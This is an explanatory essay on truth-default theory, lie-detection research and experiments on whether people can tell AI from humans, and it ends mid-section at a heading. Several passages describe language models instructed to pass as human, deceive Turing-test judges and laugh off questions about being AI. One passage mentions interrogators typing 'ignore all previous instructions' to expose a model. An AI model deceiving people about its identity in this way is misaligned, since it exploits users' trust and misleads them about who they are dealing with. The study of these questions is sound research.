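# Human trust by default and the case for requiring AI to identify itself

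## What is the truth-default, and why does it matter for AI?

Truth-default theory is an account of why people believe most of what others tell them. The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed it from the study of human deception. He argues that listeners presume honesty, without deciding to, until something makes them suspicious. The theory is about conversations between people, but a growing share of conversations are with software. Suppose a customer uses the chat window on a shop's website to ask about a late parcel. "Jane" finds the order, apologises for the delay and arranges a refund. Everything Jane writes about the parcel is true, but Jane is a language model, and the customer never wonders about this or finds out. Cases like this raise the question of whether AI should have to identify itself.

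The developer is the company that trained the model behind Jane. The deployer, here the shop, put the model into a product or service and wrote the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer usually never sees. Those instructions gave the model a persona, meaning a name, role or character to adopt, in this case a service agent called Jane. The customer can believe that Jane is human without anyone saying so.

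### From belief to suspicion and back

The core of the theory, according to Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, is that people tend to believe others and that it does not even occur to them that perhaps they shouldn't. The second claim is the distinctive one, and Levine illustrates it in *When to believe lies* with his own readers. He suggests that hardly any of them will have wondered whether he really wrote the book he mentions until he raises the question, and that most will not seriously doubt it afterwards. An experiment by David Clare and Levine provides some support. They presented participants with true and false statements, some plausible and some not, and asked part of the group to list their thoughts before anyone had brought up honesty. Fewer than 5% of those participants mentioned it.

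A listener starts in a state of passive belief. A trigger, meaning an event that makes the listener consider that the speaker may be deceiving, can end that state. Levine's examples are a visible motive to lie, a dishonest-looking manner, a message that contradicts itself or conflicts with what the listener already knows, and a warning from a third party. A weak trigger may have no effect, but a strong enough one takes the listener past a first threshold into suspicion, where the listener suspends belief, scrutinises the message and looks for evidence. The listener judges the message deceptive if the evidence reaches a second threshold, which is harder to reach. If the evidence falls short, the listener may stay suspicious for a time but eventually drifts back to believing. If it clears the speaker, the listener actively judges the message to be honest. This process can also start long after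 the conversation, since people often discover a lie later through a confession or a stray fact.

The truth-default is the state of not considering whether a message is deceptive. It is easy to confuse with truth bias, an older concept that is much easier to measure. Truth bias is the tendency to take messages as honest whether or not they are. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine measures it as the percentage of judged messages that people call honest. If participants call 60 out of 100 messages honest, the figure is 60%, however many were lies. But the experimenter's question is itself a trigger that makes participants think about deceit, so a truth-bias score measures how people lean once they have left the truth-default. Levine first meant to call his work "Truth Bias Theory" but changed the word, partly because "bias" sounds like a fault and he had come to think the tendency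 was sound.

People prompted to look for lies in experiments do slightly better than chance. Levine thinks unprompted people do far worse because they aren't trying. His favourite example, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), is the confederate, a research assistant who poses as a participant. Real participants almost never suspect one, and he puts their accuracy near zero.

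### Grice and Gilbert

One of Levine's two sources for the idea of a default is the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers are expected to give as much information as the purpose needs, be relevant, be clear, and not say what they believe to be false. Listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is following these maxims. A driver who has run out of petrol and is told that there is a garage round the corner assumes that it is open, because otherwise the remark would be no help. On this view, listeners must presume some good faith before they can decide whether to believe a remark, because without it they could not tell what the remark was for.

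The other source is the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who revived Spinoza's view that to understand a statement is already to believe it, and that rejecting it is a second step which takes effort and may never happen. The more intuitive view, usually credited to Descartes, is that people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. In one of Gilbert's experiments, people deciding whether a smile was genuine were more likely to believe it was when the experimenters interrupted them, and time pressure had a similar effect on belief in other material. Levine's version is weaker because he holds that a warning, among other things, can end the default, whereas Gilbert held that even a warning cannot stop the initial moment of belief.

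If disbelief takes extra time, people with more time should believe less. Street and Masip (2015) tested this in *The source of the truth bias*, using recordings of speakers who answered three questions about a filmed theft and either lied throughout or told the truth throughout. In the first experiment, 83 students judged each of 12 speakers after every answer. The share of "truth" judgements fell from 61% after the first answer to 56% and then 54%. Playing the answers in reverse order did not change the pattern, so the decline was not simply due to speakers seeming less honest in their later answers. Across three experiments, the decline did not depend on how much time the raters had to think. A fourth experiment suggested that it depended on whether they found a speaker's statement internally consistent. These results count against Gilbert's sequence of belief first and effort afterwards.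 They are less of a problem for Levine, who lists inconsistency among his triggers and whose claim is mainly about people who are not rating anyone.

### Why belief usually pays

Levine calls the default adaptive for two reasons. Communication would break down if people had to check every message, and most messages are honest, so a listener who believes without thinking is usually right. The second reason is an empirical claim about the base rate of lies, meaning the share of messages in a given setting that are lies.

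Most of the evidence is self-reported. For *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty per cent said none, and 5% told almost half of the lies, so the average number of lies per day describes hardly anyone. In Britain, Serota and Levine (2014) statistically distinguished prolific liars from everyone else. Quartz's *One in 10 Brits admits to lying pretty much all the time* reports that these liars make up as much as 9.7% of the population and tell about six white lies and three big ones a day. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* (2023) cites the same skewed pattern in Japan and South Korea. In a longer study, 632 participants told 116,366 lies over 91 days, or about two each per day. Lies made up 7% of their communication, and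 nearly nine in ten were little white lies.

It is reasonable to doubt people's own reports of how much they lie. In *From vulnerability to duplicity* (2025), participants who admitted to more big lies did cheat more on a word puzzle, but the correlation was only about 0.15. Still, studies have found the skew so often that it is probably real. The exact share of lies is much less certain, but the argument depends only on honest messages greatly outnumbering dishonest ones.

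Whether it makes sense to believe people by default depends on the setting. The habit can serve someone well among colleagues and still be ruinous on the phone with a fraudster. Levine accepts this, saying that trust works better where most people are honest and being deceived does little harm, and that suspicion works better where deception is common or does serious harm.

### An informed guess, or constant vigilance

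The psychologist Chris Street thinks there is no default. In *ALIED* (2015), which sets out his Adaptive Lie Detector account, he argues that listeners trade off two kinds of information. One kind is about the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false or the amount of detail in it. The other is general knowledge, such as that people mostly tell the truth, that salespeople often don't, or that a particular person rarely lies. The weaker the evidence about the statement, the more listeners rely on general knowledge. That evidence is usually weak because liars give few reliable signs. Listeners therefore guess from context, and because everyday speech is mostly honest, they usually guess that a statement is true. Where they expect lies, the same process should make them more likely to guess that it is false.

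Several findings support Street. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie to them, show a bias towards judging statements false. People can judge a statement false as quickly and easily as they judge one honest, which is odd if disbelief means overriding a default. The truth bias shrinks or disappears when raters may answer "unsure", as one would expect if much of it was guessing. Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so a defender of the theory can call whatever came before a judgement of lying a trigger. That makes it hard to see what result would count against the theory.

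That complaint seems right, and to answer it Levine would need a closed list of triggers or an independent test for them. The experiments are less decisive. Nearly all of them ask people for a verdict, and even with an "unsure" button, participants learn that there is something to be unsure about. Levine's central claim is about the customer whom nobody has asked. Street may be right about how people judge even if Levine is right that they mostly don't. Street acknowledges two gaps in his account. It does not explain how people choose among several pieces of general knowledge or combine them, and it might lead one to expect suspicion to reverse the truth bias, when suspicion often only reduces it. Levine reports never having seen a lie bias in his own data.

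Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues raised a different objection in 2010, arguing that people have a capacity for "epistemic vigilance". They reasoned from evolution that if listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people do still listen, they must have some way to filter what they hear, by checking whether a source is competent and well-disposed and whether the content fits what they already believe. This can happen without conscious doubt, much as a pedestrian on a busy pavement avoids collisions without thinking about them. It would also offer another explanation for Clare's result, since an unconscious check would not appear in a list of thoughts.

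Some evidence suggests that people are not simply gullible. Street notes that children as young as four use good evidence about a statement when they have it, rather than believing whatever they hear. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants in which people online more often rejected true information than accepted falsehoods. But people rating claims for researchers, on a subject as notorious as online misinformation, already have a reason to be wary, while the customer talking to Jane has not been given one.

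The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for a place where most speakers lie and nothing in a particular statement reveals the lie. Levine would expect listeners to keep believing unless something prompts suspicion, so they would be wrong more often as lies became more common. Street would expect listeners who know that most speakers there lie to lean towards disbelief, so they would be right more often. Sperber and Mercier would expect trust to vary with the source and the claim, so listeners would resist an unlikely story from a stranger with something to gain, even without a warning. Levine can accept much of this, since motive and implausibility are among his triggers for suspicion. They still disagree about whether listeners are always checking or start only when something triggers it.

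### Presuming honesty and presuming a human speaker

The truth-default concerns whether a statement is honest. Jane's statements were honest, but the customer was wrong about who, or what, was making them. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the assumption behind this mistake a "tacit presumption of human identity" and discuss it alongside the truth-default. People ordinarily attribute fluent, responsive conversation to a person unless something raises suspicion. The researchers placed undisclosed AI agents in small online teams, and their 786 participants could not tell the agents from human teammates above chance. However, the participants gave these judgments after the task, when the researchers' question had already prompted them to consider whether their teammates were human. The experiment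 is therefore better evidence that people cannot identify AI agents than that they presume, without being asked, that they are talking to a person.

People can stop presuming that a speaker is honest and still presume that the speaker is human, or the reverse. A customer who catches Jane misquoting the refund policy may decide that she is lying and still think of her as a person. Another may know that Jane is software and believe every word. The two doubts also have different causes. A motive to deceive is a reason to doubt a claim but hardly a reason to doubt that a person is making it, while a long, polished reply that arrives within a second may make a customer wonder whether the speaker is human without making them doubt the claim.

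Levine's defence of trust does not simply carry over to AI, either. It depends on most messages being honest. Presuming that a speaker is human is safe only where few speakers are AI, and in a shop's chat window that share can change quickly even if people remain as honest as ever. The confederates in his experiments are the closest parallel to Jane in the older research, because they too have a false identity that hardly anyone questions. However, the participants were right to presume that the confederates were human.

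Levine's and Street's accounts imply different ways that customers might stop presuming Jane is human. If the presumption works like Levine's default, customers will keep it until something makes them doubt it. A fluent Jane may never do so, but a notice at the top of the chat would. If the presumption is closer to Street's informed guess, customers who learn that shops use AI should begin to expect it without any notice, and some will then mistake a human agent for a machine.

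## How well do people detect lies?

A listener who becomes suspicious still has to judge whether the speaker is lying, and researchers have been measuring how well people do this since the 1940s. The standard summary is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, about 40 people, most of them students, each judged 16 clips of 16 strangers. The clips lasted just under a minute, and half of them were lies. The judges had no equipment or training and could not check anything.

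On average, people distinguished lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths as truths and 47% of the lies as lies. Levine calls this gap the veracity effect. It follows from truth bias, because people who lean towards answering "honest" will get more of the honest messages right.

The results vary little. No group averaged more than 73% accuracy, and fewer than one in seven groups averaged more than 60%. Police officers, court judges, psychiatrists and auditors did no better than other people who judged the same messages. People who had only silent video scored barely above chance, at 50.5%, while those who could also hear the speaker reached 54%. Some earlier exposure to the speaker raised accuracy from 52% to 56% in experiments that compared judgments made with and without it.

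Bond and DePaulo also describe the same data more favorably. The gap between how people judge truths and how they judge lies is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. Both descriptions are correct, since judges differ so little from one another that even a small average edge looks large relative to the spread. But the 54% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to act on a hunch about a stranger, because it measures how often such hunches are right.

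### How the share of lies changes the result

Of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, 343 saw exactly as many lies as truths. Levine took up this feature of the design in a reanalysis, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with a focus on truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of the 50–50 split. The underlying idea came from Hee Sun Park, who noticed as a master's student that a single average hides two quite different figures. She and Levine turned it into a simple model:

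Overall accuracy = (truth accuracy × share of truths) + (lie accuracy × share of lies)

With half the messages honest, this gives (0.61 × 0.5) + (0.47 × 0.5) = 0.54, the familiar 54%. With 90% honest, it gives (0.61 × 0.9) + (0.47 × 0.1) = 0.596, or 59.6%. Accuracy rises because the judges see more of the honest messages that they tend to get right, even though they are no better at telling lies from truths.

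By the same figures, most accusations of lying are wrong when lies are rare. Suppose 1% of messages are lies and a listener judges 10,000 messages. The listener correctly calls 47 of the 100 lies deceptive, but wrongly calls 3,861 of the 9,900 honest messages (39%) deceptive. Only 47 of the 3,908 accusations, or about 1.2%, are right.

| Share of messages that are honest | Overall accuracy | Chance that an accusation of lying is right |
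|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.4% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 11.8% |
| 99% | 60.9% | 1.2% |

In the last row, a message the listener judges to be a lie has a 1.2% chance of being one, up from 1% before the judgment, so the judgment is nearly worthless. Someone who believed all 10,000 messages would be right 99% of the time, compared with 60.9% for someone who tried to judge each one. This is the arithmetic behind Levine's claim that trusting people is usually better, although it treats all errors as equally serious, and believing one lie can do more harm than doubting a thousand true messages.

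The table's figures also depend on listeners recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies in every setting. Bond and DePaulo doubted that this would hold outside the laboratory, since people have some sense of where lying is common, and liars who can choose their setting should prefer one where people are trusting. The model has done well in the laboratory. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, whether people took part in the conversation or only watched.

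That result bears on a dispute with Judee Burgoon, whose interpersonal deception theory treats lying as an exchange in which each side reacts to the other. According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, her theory holds that people are sensitive to whether the other person is being honest, while Park and Levine's model holds that truth bias makes them insensitive to it. Bond and DePaulo's data also favour Park and Levine here. Controlled comparisons showed no significant difference in accuracy between people who talked to the speaker and people who only observed, but those who talked to the speaker were more inclined to believe them.

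### Why accuracy stays near 54%

Levine long wondered why people consistently do a little better than chance at telling lies from truths. One of the two reasons he now gives is that a few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away. For example, if 8 messages in 100 are lies so transparent that everyone catches them, and judges guess at random on the other 92, they will get 8 + 46 = 54 right on average.

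Accuracy is no higher because people judge honesty from a speaker's whole demeanour, a bundle of some eleven behaviours and impressions that occur together, and most speakers' demeanour has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. Levine calls speakers "matched" if they look as honest as they are, and "mismatched" if they are smooth liars or awkward truth-tellers. Judges tend to agree about a given speaker, so they make the same mistakes about mismatched ones. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) gives the example of an honest autistic person whose manner strikes others as deceptive.

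Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, compared four meta-analyses of the signs of lying and found little that would help people detect lies better, though many believe that knowing the signs would help. In 32 studies, liars and truth-tellers differed in eye contact by only 0.01 standard deviations, even though people across the world think that liars avoid it. In 27 studies of smiling, the difference was zero. Liars do speak at a slightly higher pitch, but the estimated difference fell from 2.26 standard deviations in 1981 to 0.21 in 2003 as studies accumulated. An effect that small may matter for theory, but it is little help in judging whether a particular stranger is lying.

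*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are hardly any reliable ones. Levine cites it for the finding that people rely more on the signs that are more informative. If so, the main problem is that liars show so few reliable signs, rather than that people have poor instincts about which ones to use.

Words are somewhat better clues to lying than gestures, since liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more. But knowing this doesn't seem to help much. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people whether liars use each of 17 verbal features more or less than truth-tellers do, and then had them judge eight accounts of unpleasant experiences, half of them invented. On average, participants answered correctly for 5.5 of the 17 features. Those who knew more gave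 true accounts slightly higher credibility ratings (a correlation of 0.14), but they rated false accounts no more accurately. When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", any advantage from knowing more was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants recognised 59% of truths and 38% of lies, and it made no difference whether they watched, listened to or read the accounts.

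Bond and DePaulo add an explanation based on how liars feel. People imagine liars as tormented by guilt, but they excuse their own lies as small or necessary and so feel little torment. The people who do look tormented are often those who badly want to be believed, whether or not they are lying.

### Suspicion catches more lies and more honest people

Around 1990, Steve McCornack and Levine tested whether warning people about possible deception would help them detect lies by making them less trusting. The warning reduced their truth bias but did not eliminate it. A decade later, Park's work on the veracity effect led Levine to reinterpret the result: suspicious people recognise more lies but fewer truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Bond and DePaulo's data fit this account, since the groups that caught more lies also tended to recognise fewer truths, with a correlation of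 −0.53.

*Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015) describes a choice between two errors, disbelieving an honest person and believing a liar. Wrongly accusing a friend can end the friendship, so in daily life people try harder to avoid the first error. A police officer may worry more about the second, which would explain the officers' bias towards "false" that Street cites. Studies have found the same bias among prisoners. This bias changes how much evidence people want before they call something a lie, but it doesn't make them better at judging the evidence.

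The gains and losses from suspicion cancel out only if lies are as common as truths. Suppose suspicion raises accuracy on lies from 47% to 57% and lowers accuracy on truths from 61% to 51%. If half the messages are honest, overall accuracy stays at 54%. If 90% are honest, it drops from 59.6% to 51.6%. General suspicion is therefore a bad policy wherever most people are honest, unless the lies it catches are particularly harmful.

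Distrust might even make people worse than chance at detecting lies. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) had 93 students watch eight videos of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of the people in the videos were lying. Some students squinted as they watched, which was meant to induce distrust, and others opened their eyes wide, which was meant to induce trust. The squinting students rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. A second study found the same reversal, and the effect was more than twice as large, at about two standard deviations. Stel and colleagues suggest that distrust makes people deliberate, which leads them to rely on false beliefs about how liars behave.

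Levine doubts both the result and the explanation. Most of the signs in question are useless, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance. To push it far below chance, a sign would have to point strongly in the wrong direction. He thinks it more likely that the few speakers in the videos included too many smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers. In their reply, *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) argue that suspicion differs from distrust, because a suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives while a distrustful person expects them to be bad. They also point to one sign that does mislead, since people expect liars to move their hands more and some evidence suggests that liars move them less.

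The distinction between suspicion and distrust is reasonable, but hand movements can't explain much of the reversal. Only 28% of the participants mentioned them. In Levine's comparison of the meta-analyses, their relation to lying was zero across 29 studies and 0.38 standard deviations in a later analysis of five studies. Both figures are far too small to explain a reversal of two standard deviations. Stel and van Dijk themselves say that the false beliefs account for only part of the effect. Until someone repeats the experiment with many more speakers, Levine's explanation seems more likely.

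Being generally distrustful does not seem to help either. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) describes a large replication in which more trusting people had a stronger truth bias but were no better or worse at detecting lies. In the paper's own three studies, with 679 participants, trusting people were no more likely than others to judge statements true. However, some of the statements were general claims, such as that alcohol lowers body temperature, and people can doubt a claim like that without doubting anyone's honesty.

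### Does the laboratory resemble life?

Giving speakers a reason to lie well seems to make little difference to how often they are caught. Critics often object that the lies in this research are trivial, since a student who pretends to have enjoyed a film has nothing to fear and so may not be nervous. In 20 studies that varied speakers' motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that lies were slightly easier to catch when the speaker was motivated. But across the whole literature, accuracy was about the same with motivated speakers (53.9%) as with unmotivated ones (53.4%). In *Why don't people lie more*, researchers paid students to be convincing in 200 videos of true and false news reports, and paid viewers to judge them correctly. The viewers still did little better than chance. The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of their true videos and 51% of their false ones, so they thought their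 lies would be easier to detect than they were.

Researchers have also tested how well people detect murderers' lies and lies between lovers, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy stays within a few points of 50%. A critic can always reply that the stakes were still too low. Levine objects that this reasoning is circular when the only evidence of low stakes is that the expected signs of lying did not appear. He is right, though Street makes much the same objection to Levine's own open-ended list of triggers.

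The 50–50 split is a more serious problem for the headline figure, but it is manageable because anyone who knows roughly how common lies are in some setting can put that share into Park and Levine's formula. The formula cannot correct for the experimenter's question, which itself triggers suspicion. Even the 47% accuracy for lies alone is probably far too high for lies that nobody has prompted people to look for.

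In another respect, the experiments understate how well people can detect lies. Participants must decide on the spot whether a stranger is lying, without knowing the stranger's motives, asking questions or looking anything up. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports this criticism from Levine's own team, who point out that real interrogators ask strategic questions to draw out the truth rather than sit watching for tell-tale signs.

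### Evidence, context and good questions

When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, few described noticing something in the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had learned the truth days, weeks or months later from physical evidence, another person or a confession. These methods can expose a lie even when the liar's behaviour gives nothing away, but by then the listener may already have acted on it.

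A listener who knows the situation can get some of this information earlier. Levine distinguishes the content of a statement from the signs around it. The number of details in an alibi is a sign, and a practised liar can supply plenty. The claim to have eaten at a particular restaurant is content, and someone who knows the town may realise that the restaurant was closed that evening. Levine therefore advises interviewers to investigate before they interview, check whatever details they can, and revise their view as new facts arrive.

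Levine describes a "probing effect", in which hearing someone question a speaker makes people more likely to believe the same answer, but no better at judging whether it is true. Questions are more useful when the questioner can check the answers. An investigator who has footage of a suspect entering a shop might keep quiet about it and ask where the suspect spent the afternoon. An innocent person has little reason to leave out the shop, while a guilty one may deny having been there and so contradict the footage. According to Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015), a summary of a review by Levine, expert questioning can reach 77% accuracy, and withholding evidence in this way raised it to 85%.

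These results are among the best, not typical, and Bond and DePaulo warn that an occasional high score is often just luck in a small study. But there is good reason to expect improvement here, because the questioner has information that the usual judge lacks. The method therefore applies only when the questioner already has evidence.

### Why people overrule machine lie detectors

Software can also look for patterns in what people say, and some programs distinguish true from false statements better than people do. Their accuracy ranges from about 60% to 90%, and a program that works on one kind of statement often fails on another. Even a good program may not help much if people can overrule it. In one earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, a program was right 69% of the time, but when people could adjust or reject its results, accuracy fell to chance.

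In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to an AI's judgments about whether someone is lying. They gave 373 participants written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, half of them deceptive, along with verdicts they said came from an AI lie detector. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers set its accuracy at either 54% or 89%. Each verdict appeared on a scale from confident "lie" to confident "truth", and participants answered on the same scale.

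The researchers scored performance by the chance that a randomly chosen truth would receive a higher honesty rating than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The better detector scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored only 0.76. People using the poor detector scored 0.57 and the detector itself scored 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' ratings differed most from the detector's when it confidently accused someone of lying. Some of this is expected, because an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. But the gap did not grow in the same way when the detector confidently judged a statement true, so people do seem to resist accusations in particular. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to participants overestimating their own ability, and suggest that the truth-default and the social cost of calling someone a liar may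 also contribute.

Participants were wrong to resist the better detector in an experiment where half the accounts were deceptive, but the same reluctance could be sensible where lies are rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 89% of truths and 89% of lies, and 1% of messages are lies. Among 10,000 messages, it would correctly flag 89 lies and wrongly flag 1,089 true messages, so fewer than 8% of the messages it flagged would be lies.

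## Can people tell an AI from a human?

People trying to detect lies do only slightly better than chance, mainly because most liars show few reliable signs of lying. A language model posing as a person might be easier to detect because it has never had a job or slept badly, but it has learned from a great deal of text by people who have. Researchers have studied whether people can detect AI in two situations. In one, they tell participants that a machine is present and ask them to find it. In the other, participants talk to someone without being warned that it might be an AI, as Jane's customer does, and the question of AI comes up only afterwards.

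### When people know that a machine is present

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge held two chats side by side for up to five minutes, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and then chose which one they thought was human. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the AI as the human half the time.

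Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. The researchers had given both models a persona, telling them to write as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, the models were picked 36% and 38% of the time. GPT-4o, also without a persona, was picked 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s (23%). A few lines of instructions, of the kind any deployer can write, were therefore enough to make people usually take GPT-4.5 for the human.

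The 73% figure means that interrogators correctly identified the human only about a quarter of the time. If they had seen no difference between their two partners, they would have been right half of the time, so they must have noticed some difference and mistaken it for a sign that the AI was human. When they explained their choices, they mentioned writing style and the flow of the conversation far more often than knowledge or reasoning.

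When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute chats (a median of 22 messages) and with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, models with suitable instructions still passed. Most interrogators in the shorter games had made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings, and models can easily imitate human answers to such questions. Interrogators who typed nonsense, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were right more often. But few people tried these tactics, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

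Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail to pass as human in Finnish. Models learn from little Finnish text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs sharply from the written form. They asked GPT-5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as human. In 36 games, 17 judges gave the right answer, 16 gave the wrong one and 3 were undecided. That is too few games to rule out that judges have a modest ability to tell an AI from a human, but they did much worse than interrogators in earlier three-party tests, who caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

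People have done better in some other tests. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites a public game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% when the partner was a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into four-member chat rooms for three minutes at a time, and the people identified the humans with 72% accuracy. This test was probably easy, because the agents ran on small open models, wrote messages more than three times as long as the humans' and sent far more of them. Thirteen of the 17 people also had a background in computing. Even so, only half of the speakers they picked as human were human.

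A much larger experiment took away the conversation altogether. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, had more than 3,800 people read short stories about things like irony and deception, each followed by one response from a person and one from a model. On each trial the reader had to pick out either the human's response or the AI's. The researchers scored them with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well people separate two categories whichever answer they lean towards. It is useful because someone who calls everything AI will catch every AI without having any skill at all. In a test where people label speakers one at a time, the formula is:

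d′ = z(share of AIs labelled AI) − z(share of humans labelled AI)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means guessing. Zhao and colleagues' readers scored 1.36 when looking for GPT-4's response and 1.10 when looking for the human's. With GPT-5, the scores dropped to 0.77 and 0.27, still above chance.

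### When nobody has raised the question

The interrogators in a Turing test can choose their questions to expose a machine. The 786 participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment had no reason to try, because they didn't suspect one. They worked by text in groups of three for ten minutes. Some groups ranked equipment for surviving a winter plane crash, some debated whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger, and some wrote a film plot. Each group included zero, one or two AI agents with ordinary first names. The agents had instructions to write casually, make occasional spelling mistakes and laugh off any question about being an AI. Half were supportive and half argumentative.

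Afterwards participants labelled each teammate "Human", "AI" or "Not sure". They labelled 31.7% of the AI agents as AI, and 27.6% of the humans. The difference between the z-scores of these two rates, called d′, is 0.117. For a judge who favours neither label, that means about 52% correct answers, compared with 50% from guessing. The result hardly changes when the "Not sure" answers are left out, and it varied little with the group's task or with whether the agents were pleasant or difficult.

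The experiment does not rule out that people have some ability to tell an AI from a human. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, and the upper end corresponds to about 55% correct, similar to people's slightly better-than-chance accuracy at detecting lies. Participants also rated the AI agents slightly less human than the real people, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale, so they may have sensed a difference too faint to act on.

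Participants judged their teammates only after the researchers asked, so a cleaner test of unprompted suspicion would use Clare's method and have people list their thoughts about a chat before anyone mentions AI. But if people can barely identify the agents in hindsight when asked, few probably did so unprompted.

### Clues that people read backwards

The chats did contain clues to which participant was the AI. Yan and colleagues trained software on the wording and timing of the messages, and it picked out the AI agent in 95.3% of the groups that had one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. It did just as well using only the wording. The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") than the humans did, and their writing was more varied in vocabulary, more positive in tone and markedly more conversational.

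Participants mostly missed these differences and got the last one backwards, since they were less likely to suspect teammates who wrote conversationally. They suspected teammates who replied quickly, repeated themselves or seemed to follow a script. Finnish judges made a similar mistake, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. When they judged by language, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about memories and tastes or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

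This probably also explains much of GPT-4.5's success. Many people still expect a machine to write stiffly, so they take slang or a missing comma as a sign of a human writer, but it is easy to prompt a model to use slang.

The software reached 95% after training on other groups' chats with the same agents. It only had to recognise the habits of two particular personas, so it might not recognise Jane.

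### Voices, faces and video calls

Speech was harder to fake, at least until recently. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine speech systems and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners answered "human" between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for recordings of two real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well enough, but their rhythm and intonation were too regular and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. The researchers collected these judgments by September 2025, so the systems are now more than a year old.

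Short recordings are harder to judge. In Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues' *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), 172 young adults heard real people and AI clones of real people read sentences, and classified 54.0% of the voices correctly (d′ = 0.20). Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A clone reading a scripted sentence does not have to take turns, hesitate or react to anyone, and those behaviors seem to be what let people identify Li and colleagues' systems as AI.

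The same participants classified 65.5% of faces correctly (a d′ of 0.85). In *Is this real?* (2026), by Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2,203 students classified only 49% correctly and mistook 69% of the artificial faces for real ones, although those faces came from an older type of generator. Newer fakes are evidently not always harder to spot. The tests also differed in other ways, as Ivory and colleagues first showed people labelled examples and gave them some practice. A second group of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' students correctly classified 63% of ten-second videos, many of which were face swaps.

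The clearest evidence that people can recognise an AI comes from live video. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) describes 200 video calls between paid participants, who had no warning, and AI avatars instructed to pass as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1% said they never had. Many mentioned unnatural movement, odd facial expressions or the tone of voice. The avatars also took almost four seconds on average to reply, while people take about a quarter of a second. The reported recognition times may be unreliable, because the researchers asked participants how long they took to realise that they were talking to an AI, which gave away the answer and invited hindsight. But most participants named something specific that had struck them, so people can apparently stop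 presuming a human speaker without prompting when an AI has visible faults.

### What a judgement of "AI" is worth

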